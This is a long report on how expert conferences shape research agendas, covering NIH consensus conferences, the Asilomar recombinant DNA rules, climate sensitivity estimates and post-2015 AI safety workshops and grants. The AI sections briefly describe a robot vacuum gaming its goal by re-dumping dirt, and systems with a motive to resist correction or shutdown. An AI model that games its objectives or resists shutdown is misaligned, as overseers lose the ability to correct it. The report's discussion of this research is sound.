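Doctors who knew about one of the breast cancer conferences followed its recommendations more often, but Kaluzny explains that they were already practising differently before the conference. An evaluator who surveyed doctors only once, afterwards, would have mistaken this difference for an effect of the statement.

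Ignorance and disagreement can't explain much of the problem. *Do practice guidelines guide practice?* (1989) reports on a Canadian consensus statement that recommended fewer caesareans. Between 87% and 94% of obstetricians in Ontario knew about it, and more than 80% agreed with it. Many said they had changed their practice, but hospital records showed little or no change.

Whether doctors change their practice also depends on things a printed statement doesn't affect. Sox mentions how much effort the new method takes to learn, what colleagues do, whether a hospital has the equipment, and whether doctors earn more by doing more procedures. Practice did change in Norway, where pregnant women had fewer ultrasound scans on average after a consensus conference on the subject. But the country's health directorate had adopted the conference's statement as the national guideline, and Kaluzny suspects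 that the adoption mattered more than the statement itself.

The choice of topics may have contributed too, since some of the conferences had little medical practice to change. According to Baratz, the RAND team advised NIH to check, before choosing a topic, whether doctors were already doing what a panel was likely to recommend.

These results are limited because they come from one state and a few early conferences, and some doctors may have changed their practice after the researchers stopped counting. The NIH conferences also compare better with other kinds of evidence than one might expect. Sox describes a review of ten studies that tried to trace how a medical evaluation, such as a clinical trial, affected what doctors did. Only two found strong evidence of an effect.

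### Who chose the questions and the panel

Panellists could recommend research only on the subjects they had considered, so the planning committee's questions shaped the research agenda as well as the advice to doctors. A team led by the psychologist Paul Wortman studied eight of the conferences held between 1980 and 1982 and attended some of them. They concluded that the programme's most serious problem was how NIH selected questions and panellists.

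Wortman's team classified 84 questions. Most were about the benefits of a treatment and when to use it, and only five concerned economics, law or ethics. Baratz says the questions tended to reflect the concerns of NIH staff. Panellists and speakers were often acquaintances of those staff, which helps explain why they came from a fairly narrow part of medical science.

The clearest example of a question left off the agenda comes from a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children. Doctors already suspected a link with aspirin, but the planners left the question out because they thought science could not yet answer it. Audience members and some panellists objected, so the panel added a short passage on aspirin. Within a year, another government health agency made a fairly definitive statement about the link.

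The planners had followed their own rules, which called for enough evidence to answer each question. But weak evidence on an important question is a good reason to recommend research on it. A rule that suits treatment advice can therefore exclude the best candidates from a research agenda.

In 1980, NIH staff described liver transplants as "still largely an experimental procedure", but pressure from Congress and the press led NIH to hold a conference on them in 1983. Insurers were unlikely to pay for an experimental procedure and much more likely to pay for an accepted therapy, so the panel's decision on whether transplants were still experimental would also affect who could afford one. The sociologists Gerald Markle and Daryl Chubin argued that the question of insurance coverage shaped the panel's statement even though the participants barely discussed it.

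At first, NIH sometimes chose panels with equal numbers of people from each side of a controversy, but their discussions tended to "degenerate into unconstructive debate". Later, it looked for panelists who had not published an opinion on the topic. Critics complained that these panels favoured current medical practice or whatever NIH already supported.

A panel without specialists could also misjudge the evidence. In 1984, a panel recommended that all Americans over age two eat less fat and cholesterol. It relied partly on a drug trial in men with a high risk of heart disease. The physician Edward Ahrens objected that nobody could safely extend its results to women and small children. Whether or not the advice was right, the panel could have admitted this gap and asked for studies of the people the trial left out.

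In 1990, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended improvements to the programme. In the National Academies' *Recommendations for Program Function*, the committee proposed that NIH ask the public and professional groups to suggest questions, and that someone from outside NIH chair each planning committee. It also wanted panels to say which matters they lacked the evidence to judge, identify specific areas for research, and report minority opinions, which only two statements had included until then.

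Wortman's team had suggested that panellists draft their answers before the conference, so that they wouldn't have to finish everything overnight. The committee disagreed because it thought an early draft would prejudge the issue. The case for starting early seems stronger for research recommendations, because panellists can list what earlier studies failed to measure without committing themselves to a view on the treatment. Research proposals written late at night are also likely to be less careful.

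### What makes a recommendation easier to fund

Nobody seems to have compared the recommendations that NIH funded with those it didn't, so any explanation of why some were funded has to rely on comparisons between programmes. The most obvious difference between programmes is whether the people receiving the advice had money to spend and had asked how to spend it.

The office that ran the consensus conferences was in a weak position. The Institute of Medicine committee wrote in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Program Structure* that the office should be an equal partner with the institutes in setting the programme's agenda, and might report directly to the NIH director. Baratz contrasts the programme with the National Center for Health Care Technology, another federal body of the time. That centre could pay for the research its assessments found necessary, and its assessments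 directly affected what Medicare covered. Budget cuts ended its work in 1981, so its record is too short to show whether this arrangement produced better research.

In 2012, NIH convened a panel of experts to advise its director on how to coordinate and fund rehabilitation research. After the panel reported, NIH drew up an agenda for acting on its recommendations, according to *Leadership of the ultimate interdisciplinary team*, an account by the official who took charge of NIH's rehabilitation research centre in 2015. That official was describing their own achievements, and NIH had probably already decided to do something before it asked for advice. Still, the panel could tell the director what NIH should do, whereas the 1998 brain injury panel was not supposed to address a specific agency.

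Asilomar's organisers had a similar advantage, because an NIH committee was already waiting for rules and the scientists needed safer bacteria for their own experiments. But few readers of an NIH consensus statement needed its research recommendations to continue their work.

Naming an agency and a sum isn't enough to get a recommendation funded. The Johnstown group asked for $47 million for NIH's neurology institute, $30 million for rehabilitation centres under the Department of Education, $18 million for a centre to write treatment guidelines and $5 million for tracking injuries. The requests were clear, but nobody who controlled a budget had promised to consider them.

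Recommendations also need to be specific enough to check. If a panel on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder calls for "more long-term research" on children who take stimulants, an institute could point to almost any existing project and say it had complied. If the panel asks whether children who take stimulants for ten years do better at school than similar children who stop after two, an official can search the current grants for a study that addresses the question. The panel can leave the study's design to researchers, who will probably know more about it than people chosen for having no published opinion on the subject.

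NIH eventually moved towards this kind of checking. Murray's 2014 plan was to compare research needs with the grants NIH already funded, agree with the institutes on which gaps to fill, and coordinate calls for proposals. The office had also set up annual reports in which institutes described their work on questions the US Preventive Services Task Force could not answer for lack of evidence. An institute could still decide that a question wasn't worth the money, but it would have to report that it had done no work on it.

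When the funder is closely involved in a meeting, it is harder to tell whether the meeting mattered, because the funder may have planned to pay for the research anyway. Before the meeting, the funder could write down which projects it expects to support over the next three years and seal the list. Anyone evaluating the meeting could then see which of the funded recommendations were not on the list. This would cost almost nothing, and a foundation that pays for both an AI safety workshop and the grants that follow could do the same.

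## Deciding when an agenda expires: how long earlier framings lasted

A funder that acts on a workshop's advice will eventually have to decide whether the advice still holds. Different parts go out of date at different speeds, as NIH's work on recombinant DNA shows. After 1978, NIH changed its safety rules about every three months. It also had a plan for research on safety questions, which it meant to update once a year. The underlying framing, that safety means keeping engineered organisms inside the laboratory, had no review date and has lasted about fifty years.

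### How NIH loosened the DNA rules

NIH's original rules of July 1976 were strict. Like the Asilomar statement, they matched each type of experiment to physical and biological containment, and they banned some experiments. In the 1983 history *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot, a senior NIH official, describes scientists at the highest of the four physical containment levels working through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

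NIH's advisory committee was already drafting revisions in the spring of 1977. That June, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Sydney Brenner, who had helped organise Asilomar, attended, according to an archive entry for the proceedings. But the workshop was about infection, which few of Asilomar's participants knew much about. Its proceedings, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K-12*, appeared in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*.

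The Falmouth conclusion mattered because most recombinant DNA experiments used the K-12 strain of E. coli. NIH published its proposed new rules in September 1977, eight months before the Falmouth proceedings came out, so many people who commented on the rules that autumn probably hadn't seen the evidence in full.

Viruses were a harder problem, since a tumour virus had started the controversy. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) had its own committee on recombinant DNA, which met at weekends at Heathrow Airport. John Tooze, EMBO's former executive director, recalls in a history published by EMBO that many of the people involved wanted to do the experiments themselves. They also arranged a test in which Ken Murray put DNA from polyoma, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, and the team gave the bacteria to mice to see whether the mice would develop polyoma.

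The committee's main argument was that cloning a virus's DNA should be safer than keeping tubes of the virus. A virus particle has evolved to infect cells, but a piece of its DNA inside a bacterium has lost most of what it needs to do so. Tooze took this argument to Washington in December 1977, and to his surprise NIH suggested a joint workshop in Britain.

The workshop took place at Ascot in early 1978. Afterwards, NIH stopped requiring its third level of physical containment for this research, and Tooze is sure that the European committee had a lot to do with it. He also asks whether cloning anything else could be really dangerous if cloning virus DNA is safe. The implication goes too far, since a bacterium with a toxin gene could be dangerous because of what it makes, even if it never infects anyone with a virus.

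Tooze remembers the Americans arriving "anxious to use this as a way of dismantling where they'd got themselves". So people on both sides wanted looser rules before the discussion started. Their argument could still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement between opponents would have been. Because they already wanted looser rules, it is also hard to credit the two workshops with the decision to loosen them. The workshops probably had more influence on which rules NIH loosened, and they gave officials reasons they could defend in public.

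Officials did have to defend them. After another meeting, on plant pathogens, NIH published a second set of proposals in July 1978. It mailed the 136-page document to more than 2,500 people, and about 170 replied. After a public hearing in September, NIH issued the new rules on 22 December. Most experiments now needed less containment, and some of the safest were exempt from the rules.

The original rules had lasted less than two and a half years. In 1983, Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. He worked for NIH and had reason to defend its decisions, but this record is still much better evidence than anyone had at Falmouth, because scientists had made many of the clones under the weaker precautions.

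NIH also widened its advisory committee, which had begun with 14 scientists and gained two lay members in 1976. From 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Local safety committees had to include at least two people from outside the institution. The critics of Asilomar had wanted this sort of representation, but they got it just as NIH was exempting many experiments from the rules.

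The most useful change for anyone planning a workshop was a procedure for amending the rules, which let NIH correct an overcautious rule without calling another Asilomar. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and an official made the final decision. Between April 1979 and August 1982, NIH published 13 notices of changes, most of which relaxed the rules.

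NIH was slower to organise research on the risks. It had supported some experiments earlier, but it proposed a formal programme only in April 1979, after the main loosening. The first annual update followed in September 1980, but the second did not appear until December 1982.

The committee's work kept shrinking. In 2019, NIH ended its case-by-case review of trials that put new genes into patients. Researchers had been reporting such trials to both NIH and the Food and Drug Administration, a duplication that did not exist elsewhere in clinical research.

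### Fifty years of containment

NIH loosened the rules without changing the framing. Officials moved experiments between containment levels or exempted them, but they still asked how securely a laboratory had to hold an organism. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* credits Asilomar with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use.

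The containment framing lasted partly because containment works. A laboratory that grows a dangerous virus needs controlled airflow and trained staff, regardless of what anyone thinks of Asilomar. But containment helps much less with organisms that people intend to release.

Later meetings modelled on Asilomar dealt with subjects that fitted its framing less and less well. The leaders of the original conference who returned in 2000 still defended their narrow focus on safety. In 2010, about 175 people went to Asilomar to discuss geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to limit global warming. Nobody can test the regional effects of particles in the upper atmosphere inside a sealed room, and the organisers arrived at broad principles, such as open research and public involvement, instead of containment levels.

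Containment was also irrelevant at the December 2015 summit on human gene editing in Washington, because a child born from an edited embryo could pass the change on. The organisers wrote that it would be irresponsible to proceed with such editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Asilomar's organisers had ruled out questions about whether a use was appropriate. According to Cobb, later summits, the latest in 2023, have opposed such editing.

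When NIH (2024) added organisms with gene drives to its guidelines, it kept to the older approach and dealt only with research in contained settings. That was reasonable for guidelines on laboratory research, but it didn't address spread through wild populations, which is what scientists design gene drives to do and what makes them unusual.

The anniversary summit of February 2025 was a more deliberate attempt to move on. At the start, about 75 people stood in a circle on the beach and threw sand into a pit to bury the 1975 meeting (Cohen, 2025, *Fifty years after ‘Asilomar,’ scientists meet again to debate biotech’s modern-day threats*). One of the summit's five themes was "Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment". John Marken, who organised it with Richard Murray, complains in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the mindset of 1975 "fundamentally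 equated physical containment of engineered organisms with safety".

This was already a practical problem, since American farmers use engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres, as a participant pointed out afterwards in Rice University's account. In Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, Marken gives a more futuristic example, bacteria that live in concrete and repair its cracks. Yet someone at the summit asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for measuring the environmental risks under discussion, and was told it did not.

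Some of the participants' proposals came directly from the meeting whose agenda they had just set aside. For example, they discussed "environmental safety levels" for engineered organisms in soil and water, modelled on the laboratory levels. The two may share little more than a name, because a laboratory level describes how strong the barriers are, while a level for release would have to describe how far an organism spreads, what it displaces and whether anyone could remove it. One of the summit's published statements offers a first list of things to assess.

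Another group proposed "data access levels" for AI models trained on biological data, with tighter access to riskier models. They knew that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, had left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the model online. Files are much easier to copy and spread than physical virus samples. The proposal's supporters accepted that access levels wouldn't be enough and suggested adding measures such as encryption and checks on users.

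The 2025 participants departed more clearly from the 1975 agenda on weapons, a subject the organisers had then ruled out. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) lists it among the five themes of the 2025 meeting, and participants published a condemnation of biological weapons. They took up the subject partly because of new evidence that several countries and groups had been ignoring the treaty that had seemed to settle the matter.

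NIH has only recently begun to reconsider its framing. To mark the guidelines' fortieth anniversary, it announced a workshop in July 2017 to examine the whole system of oversight (notice reproduced in MABioN's *Too Shy to Ask the Listserv*, 2025). Eight years later, NIH's director promised to cover risks beyond recombinant DNA and to cut oversight of routine work that no longer needed it (Bhattacharya 2025, in *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*). NIH released a draft in August 2026 that will replace the existing guidelines, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). A comparison by NIH (2026) shows how much would change.

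| | Existing guidelines | Draft of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings research under the rules | Use of recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA | A known or possible danger to human health from listed kinds of material |
| Unmodified microbes that cause human disease | Outside the rules | Included |
| Low-risk experiments | The whole local committee reviews those that need its approval | One member can approve some types |
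| Engineered plants | Some experiments need approval | Outside the rules |

NIH would therefore stop treating the use of a technique as the sign of danger, which changes the framing. For half a century, a harmless bacterium with an added gene could need more paperwork under these guidelines than a natural pathogen. But the draft still covers only biomedical research in laboratories, and only risks to human health. It drops plants, which may simply remove an overlap, since other federal agencies regulate engineered crops. Dropping them also takes NIH further from the environmental questions raised at the 2025 summit. NIH planned to publish the final version in autumn 2026, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026).

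A separate federal policy departs further from the idea that enough containment makes any experiment acceptable. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes an outright ban on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means research that makes pathogens more harmful. A ban is closer to what some participants at Asilomar had wanted.

### A number that hardly moved

It is easier to see whether a framing lasted because it was right when the framing is a number. In 1979, a small panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Using two early global climate models, the panel arrived at a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’* explains that the accepted range was much the same almost forty years later.

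Carbon dioxide alone would cause only about 1 °C of that warming. The rest depends on feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground, and scientists find the effect of clouds especially hard to model. So one explanation for the stable range is that the physics was difficult and the panel had judged the uncertainty well.

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues offered another explanation in *Anchoring devices in science for policy* (1998). As Lahn summarises their argument in *Boundary Objects*, modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models. When they later had to explain their results to governments, the range became a shorthand for how serious climate change would be. In 1995, Bert Bolin, who chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), presented the range to the first conference of the UN climate treaty as one of the main scientific findings.

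By that stage, people were treating climate sensitivity as a property of the planet that scientists ought to measure, which created demand for more research. Modellers and officials could use the same figures for different purposes without agreeing on exactly what the figures meant. Both groups had reason to keep a familiar range because it was useful to them.

If the range was only an anchor, we would expect assessors to have kept it even when the evidence supported a different one. The 2000s provide a rough test. *Climate change and the Precautionary Principle* (van der Sluijs and Turkenburg, 2006) describes eight estimates of climate sensitivity with central values from 2 to 6 °C and 95th percentiles from about 5 to 9 °C. The models behind the IPCC's projections had sensitivities between 1.7 and 4.2 °C.

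Van der Sluijs and Turkenburg object that the IPCC's 1996 and 2001 projections didn't reflect this uncertainty. That is a bit unfair, because much of the evidence they cite came out in 2004 and 2005. The IPCC's 2007 report is a better test. It raised the bottom of the likely range to 2 °C and gave about 3 °C as the most likely value, but left the top at 4.5 °C. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom back to 1.5 °C and, as Pearce (2013) noticed, declined to give a best estimate because the lines of evidence conflicted.

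So the assessors moved the range when they thought they had reason to, though never far. By "likely", the IPCC means a probability of at least two in three, which leaves plenty of room for values above 4.5 °C, but people who read only the headline range could easily miss that. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that consensus estimates become anchored in policymakers' minds, while the more extreme possibilities get too little attention.

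In *A comprehensive explainer of climate sensitivity to CO2*, Karlsen (2023) reports that the IPCC's current likely range is 2.5 to 4.0 °C and that a 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues greatly influenced it. The new range is half as wide as Charney's and lies entirely inside it, which is strong evidence against the idea that a wrong range had lasted four decades out of habit. But Charney's range was three degrees wide, so it could have contained the true value without much skill, and people may still have paid too little attention to the extremes during those decades. Both explanations are probably partly true.

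An assessor could reduce anchoring by asking experts for their own estimates before showing them the previous range. Some anchoring would remain, because climate scientists already know Charney's numbers, but the assessor could see whether estimates moved towards the old range during the meeting.

The framing behind the number has proved even more durable. Lahn explains that climate sensitivity helped make global temperature the usual measure of danger. The European Union adopted a limit of 2 °C in 1996, and the countries in the UN climate treaty adopted it in 2010. When activists and developing countries objected that 2 °C was unsafe, they asked for 1 or 1.5 °C rather than a different measure, such as the number of people who lose their homes or crops. Temperature may well be the best measure, but the critics' use of it doesn't prove that, because they needed a proposal that negotiators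 would recognise.

### What happened to a hundred questions

Lists of research questions should be easier to retire than framings, since questions can be answered, but hardly anyone checks which ones have been. Conservation scientists are an exception. In 2008, researchers and conservation organisations held a workshop to choose the 100 questions whose answers would do most to protect the world's biodiversity. They started with 2,291 suggestions from 761 conservationists and 12 academics, according to *100 Questions to Conserve Global Biodiversity*, and narrowed them down by discussion and voting.

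About a decade later, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues revisited the list in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*. They asked 222 conservation scientists and practitioners to rate ten randomly chosen questions each, which gave about 22 ratings per question. They then searched for review articles published since 2009 and estimated that an average of 53 dealt with each question.

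The correlation between a question's relevance and the number of reviews on it was only 0.29. Four of the ten best-studied questions were about climate change, as were four of the ten that people rated most relevant. Questions about fresh water also scored highly for relevance but had far fewer reviews. In a separate search covering five years, Jucker and colleagues found 72% more publications on marine conservation than on freshwater conservation.

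Jucker and colleagues classed 21 questions as neglected because they scored above the midpoint for relevance but below it for number of reviews. Besides those on fresh water, many were about how social forces such as education and economic growth affect people's treatment of nature, or about whether conservation projects work. Three of the five least-studied questions on the whole list were about the effects of conservation projects, a worrying gap for the people who run them.

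If research effort were unrelated to relevance, about 25 of the 100 questions would fall into the neglected group by chance. The actual number was 21, so researchers seem to have followed the priorities only weakly. Even this weak link could have arisen because people gave higher ratings to subjects they knew well, which would make heavily studied questions seem more relevant.

We also can't tell whether the list changed anything, because Jucker and colleagues didn't examine the questions the workshop rejected. The suggestions that narrowly missed the final hundred would make a good comparison group. If researchers wrote just as many reviews on those, the workshop's choice probably made little difference.

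Citations give a hint of how people used the list. Of the 229 papers that had cited it by July 2016, 70 did so to justify research on one of its topics, 104 did so to support a general remark about the importance of biodiversity, and 32 contained lists of their own. So fewer than a third connected the list to a particular piece of research, and some of those researchers had surely chosen their topic already.

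Organisers also can't tell when to remove a question by counting reviews. A question with fifty reviews might be answered or still in dispute. When the workshop adopts each question, an organiser who wants the list to expire properly should write down what would count as an answer.

NIH used a blunter method for its consensus statements. Once a statement was more than five years old, NIH marked it as a historical document and warned readers that parts of it might be out of date or wrong. This takes little work, and a doctor who finds an old statement online will at least know to look for something newer. But the five-year cutoff is arbitrary, and the warning didn't distinguish sound recommendations from dangerous ones, or research questions that had been answered from those nobody had studied. A better notice would name the recommendations that were still sound.

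### Signs that a framing has outlived its evidence

A growing number of exemptions is a good warning that a framing may be out of date. By 1982, NIH had exempted many kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, while its guidelines still did not cover natural pathogens. Each exemption was sensible, but together they suggested that the use of recombinant DNA was a poor guide to whether an experiment was dangerous. NIH took more than forty years to propose a different criterion.

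People may also start describing new work by what it isn't. "Beyond conventional containment" covers farm bacteria, gene drives and organisms in concrete, which have little in common except that the old framing doesn't fit them. An organiser who needs a title like that for a session should consider whether the subject deserves its own meeting, with different guests.

Another bad sign is that better answers stop changing decisions. Narrowing the range for climate sensitivity was an achievement, but it can't show how much carbon soils and forests will release as they warm. As governments plan to bring emissions down to zero, questions like that may matter more to them than narrowing the estimate of warming from doubled carbon dioxide by another tenth of a degree.

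Asking the field's own experts whether the framing still holds is not a reliable check, because people tend to rate familiar questions as important. In Jucker and colleagues' survey, people with longer careers knew more of the topics but tended to rate the questions as less relevant, so the problem isn't simply older people favoring old questions. A better panel would include some people who work on problems the original meeting left out.

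Organisers can make it easier to decide when an agenda has expired by writing down the assumptions their framing depends on and asking a named person to check them every year or two. At Asilomar, one assumption was that engineered organisms would stay in the laboratory unless something went wrong. Anyone checking it would have had to reject it by 1989 at the latest, when people in Estonia used engineered bacteria to clean up a phenol spill.

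## AI safety workshops since 2015 and the research that followed

In January 2015, about 80 people met for a long weekend in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss how to keep AI beneficial. Six months later, a new grant programme had chosen 37 teams to work on the question. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that helped pay for the meeting, called it a "landmark" in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The dates and most of the names are public, so we can check how much the meeting added to what its organisers already had.

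### What the organisers already had

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit founded in 2014, ran the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The scientific committee had eleven members, including the three founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Journalists could not attend, and nobody could share another participant's remarks without permission. Participants spent three hours on each of four subjects: the economy, how and when people might build human-level AI, whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves (an "intelligence explosion"), and law and ethics.

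Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, both on the committee, had discussed these subjects before. In 2008 and 2009 they chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its members mostly doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, but they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had also published its own technical agenda in 2014.

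The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark, FLI's president, drafted a list of priorities, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). The version dated 23 January came out 18 days after the meeting ended and cites more than 90 works, so most of the ideas were already in print before the meeting. The meeting probably contributed more to the list's review than to its contents. The drafters thanked 17 people by name for their comments, and 15 of them are in the conference's group photograph.

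The programme also had no session on verification, validity, security or control, the four technical headings that made the list memorable. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the version published in *AI Magazine*, explains verification as proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"), and validity as ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted effects ("Did I build the right system?"). It explains security as preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system, and control as keeping people meaningfully in charge once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

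The difference between verification and validity matters because a proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A developer can prove this and still build something harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was a bad requirement. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy the requirement by repeatedly dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. The developer should have asked for a clean floor. No further proof would catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

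Russell and colleagues also listed harder problems for more capable systems. One is how an AI system could prove that its own improved successor will be safe. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength can't prove its own consistency, so the AI system can't use proofs in the obvious way to show that an equally powerful successor's reasoning is sound. On control, they discussed "corrigible" systems, which don't resist when people try to correct them or shut them down. Building one is difficult because a system that is shut down can't finish its task, so almost any task gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

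Outside computer science, the list covered unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons.

### The letter and the donor

FLI also published an open letter in January calling for research of this kind. Its signatories included DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and eventually numbered more than 8,000. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, this agreement among researchers led the entrepreneur Elon Musk to commit $10 million to research. Musk said he was doing so because leading AI researchers thought safety was important and he agreed with them.

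The letter can't fully explain Musk's donation, because he would probably have given money to somebody anyway. He had spoken in Puerto Rico in the session on the intelligence explosion, and he had warned publicly about AI the year before. The letter may have affected the amount and the timing, and it gave him a good public reason to donate, since a donor sounds more credible following experts than leading them.

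The meeting and the letter probably had more influence on how the money was spent. Musk could have given it to one or two institutes that already shared his concerns. Instead, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held an open, peer-reviewed competition, and nearly 300 teams applied. It planned to award about $7 million to 37 of them, with additional money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million, or about $176,000 per recipient. That average is a bit misleading, because FLI had recommended $1.5 million for one Oxford centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

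The competition also reached well beyond the people invited to Puerto Rico. In January 2017, FLI held a workshop where 25 people gave talks on the funded projects, and only 11 of them are in the photograph of the Puerto Rico meeting. Some of the other 14 may have been at the meeting and missed the photograph. But people such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Percy Liang of Stanford had large research groups outside the small circle already worried about advanced AI.

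It is harder to know what the grantees would have studied without the money. The roughly 260 unsuccessful teams would make a good comparison group, especially those that narrowly missed funding.

### Where some of the grants led

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the AAAI, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting and commented on the list. His grant was for systems that detect when they face something their designers did not anticipate, and respond by acting cautiously or asking a person for help. Part of the plan was to combine anomaly detection with a method that measures the confidence of each prediction, so that a classifier would not confidently mislabel a kind of object absent from its training data. Dietterich's colleague Alan Fern presented the work in 2016, and Dietterich presented it in 2017. Dietterich said in the funder's press release that the grant would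 "launch" this research. This is fairly good evidence of a change in direction, although people tend to say such things in funders' press releases.

Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute wanted to infer people's preferences from their behaviour without assuming that they act rationally. Someone who keeps procrastinating, for example, doesn't necessarily prefer unfinished work. The institute reports that Evans discussed a paper on "ignorant and inconsistent agents" at the 2017 meeting. He and his co-authors had probably begun that work before the grant, because the paper appeared at a conference in February 2016 and most of the grants were due to start only around September 2015.

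Benja Fallenstein at MIRI received money to study corrigibility and related problems. The proposal begins by citing FLI's research priorities, but MIRI had influenced those priorities first. In them, Russell and colleagues had cited several reports by Fallenstein and other MIRI researchers on the same problems, and the proposal is mostly about continuing "preliminary efforts". The grant may still have paid for more of this work than MIRI could otherwise have afforded.

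The most consequential grantee was probably Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. He proposed to study systems that act as a human operator would have acted if involved, which would give people some of the benefits of control without having to supervise every decision. In June 2017, after moving to OpenAI, he and five colleagues published a method for training an AI system on people's choices between pairs of short video clips of its behaviour. Companies later used the same basic idea to train chatbots.

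Four of the six authors (Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind) had been at FLI's second large meeting five months earlier. The meeting may have helped, but we can't tell without knowing when the project began. The project might have happened anyway, since Christiano and Legg had both been in Puerto Rico too, all four already worked on closely related problems, and the two companies' safety researchers had plenty of other reasons to talk.

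"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) is slightly more likely to have come from a partnership that began in Puerto Rico. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote it, and both are in the photograph. They studied how to stop a learning system without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Here too the subject was older than the partnership, because Armstrong had already written about corrigibility with MIRI researchers. He and Orseau may also have known each other before Puerto Rico.

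Some of the money paid for more meetings. FLI recommended $180,000 for three workshops organised with the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and work. In 2016, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day colloquium. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, though only about 15 were present on a typical day. The hosts reported some new collaborations, and participants started building simple test environments for checking, for example, whether a learning system accepts interruption. Participants said they would have liked more structure, and the hosts decided to make any future event shorter.

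### Twenty-three principles

FLI held its second large meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, an obvious reference to the 1975 conference there. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes two days of grantees' talks followed by a conference of two and a half days. The sponsors included Musk, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers of the Asilomar meeting wanted to find out whether people in AI had a shared vision and, if so, what it was. Before the meeting, they condensed opinions from existing reports into a list of principles, surveyed the participants, and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle, and some proposed new principles or competing versions of existing ones. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every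 version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

This procedure was more careful than a show of hands on a text that participants had barely seen, and it let people object without standing up in front of famous colleagues. But the 90% rule favours statements that few people mind, since about 15 participants could block a principle if all of them voted. Offering several versions makes this worse, because the vaguest wording has the best chance of passing.

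Participants could vote for the same principle even if they disagreed about how soon AI would be dangerous. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that, since experts disagree, people should avoid strong assumptions about the limits of future AI. He wrote that, as a scientist, he was against unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. A participant who expected superintelligence within a decade could support the same principle.

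That makes the principles a poor research agenda, since researchers can't tell from them which question to study next. They had more influence on other statements of principle. In March 2023, FLI also quoted one of them in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which the participants hadn't voted on.

### How accurate is the main critique?

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that FLI copied the worst features of the 1975 meeting. They think FLI used the principles to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today, and that its meeting excluded the public and helped companies control how governments regulate AI. They contrast the hypothetical superintelligence that concerned the meeting with harms that researchers had already documented, such as surveillance and discrimination.

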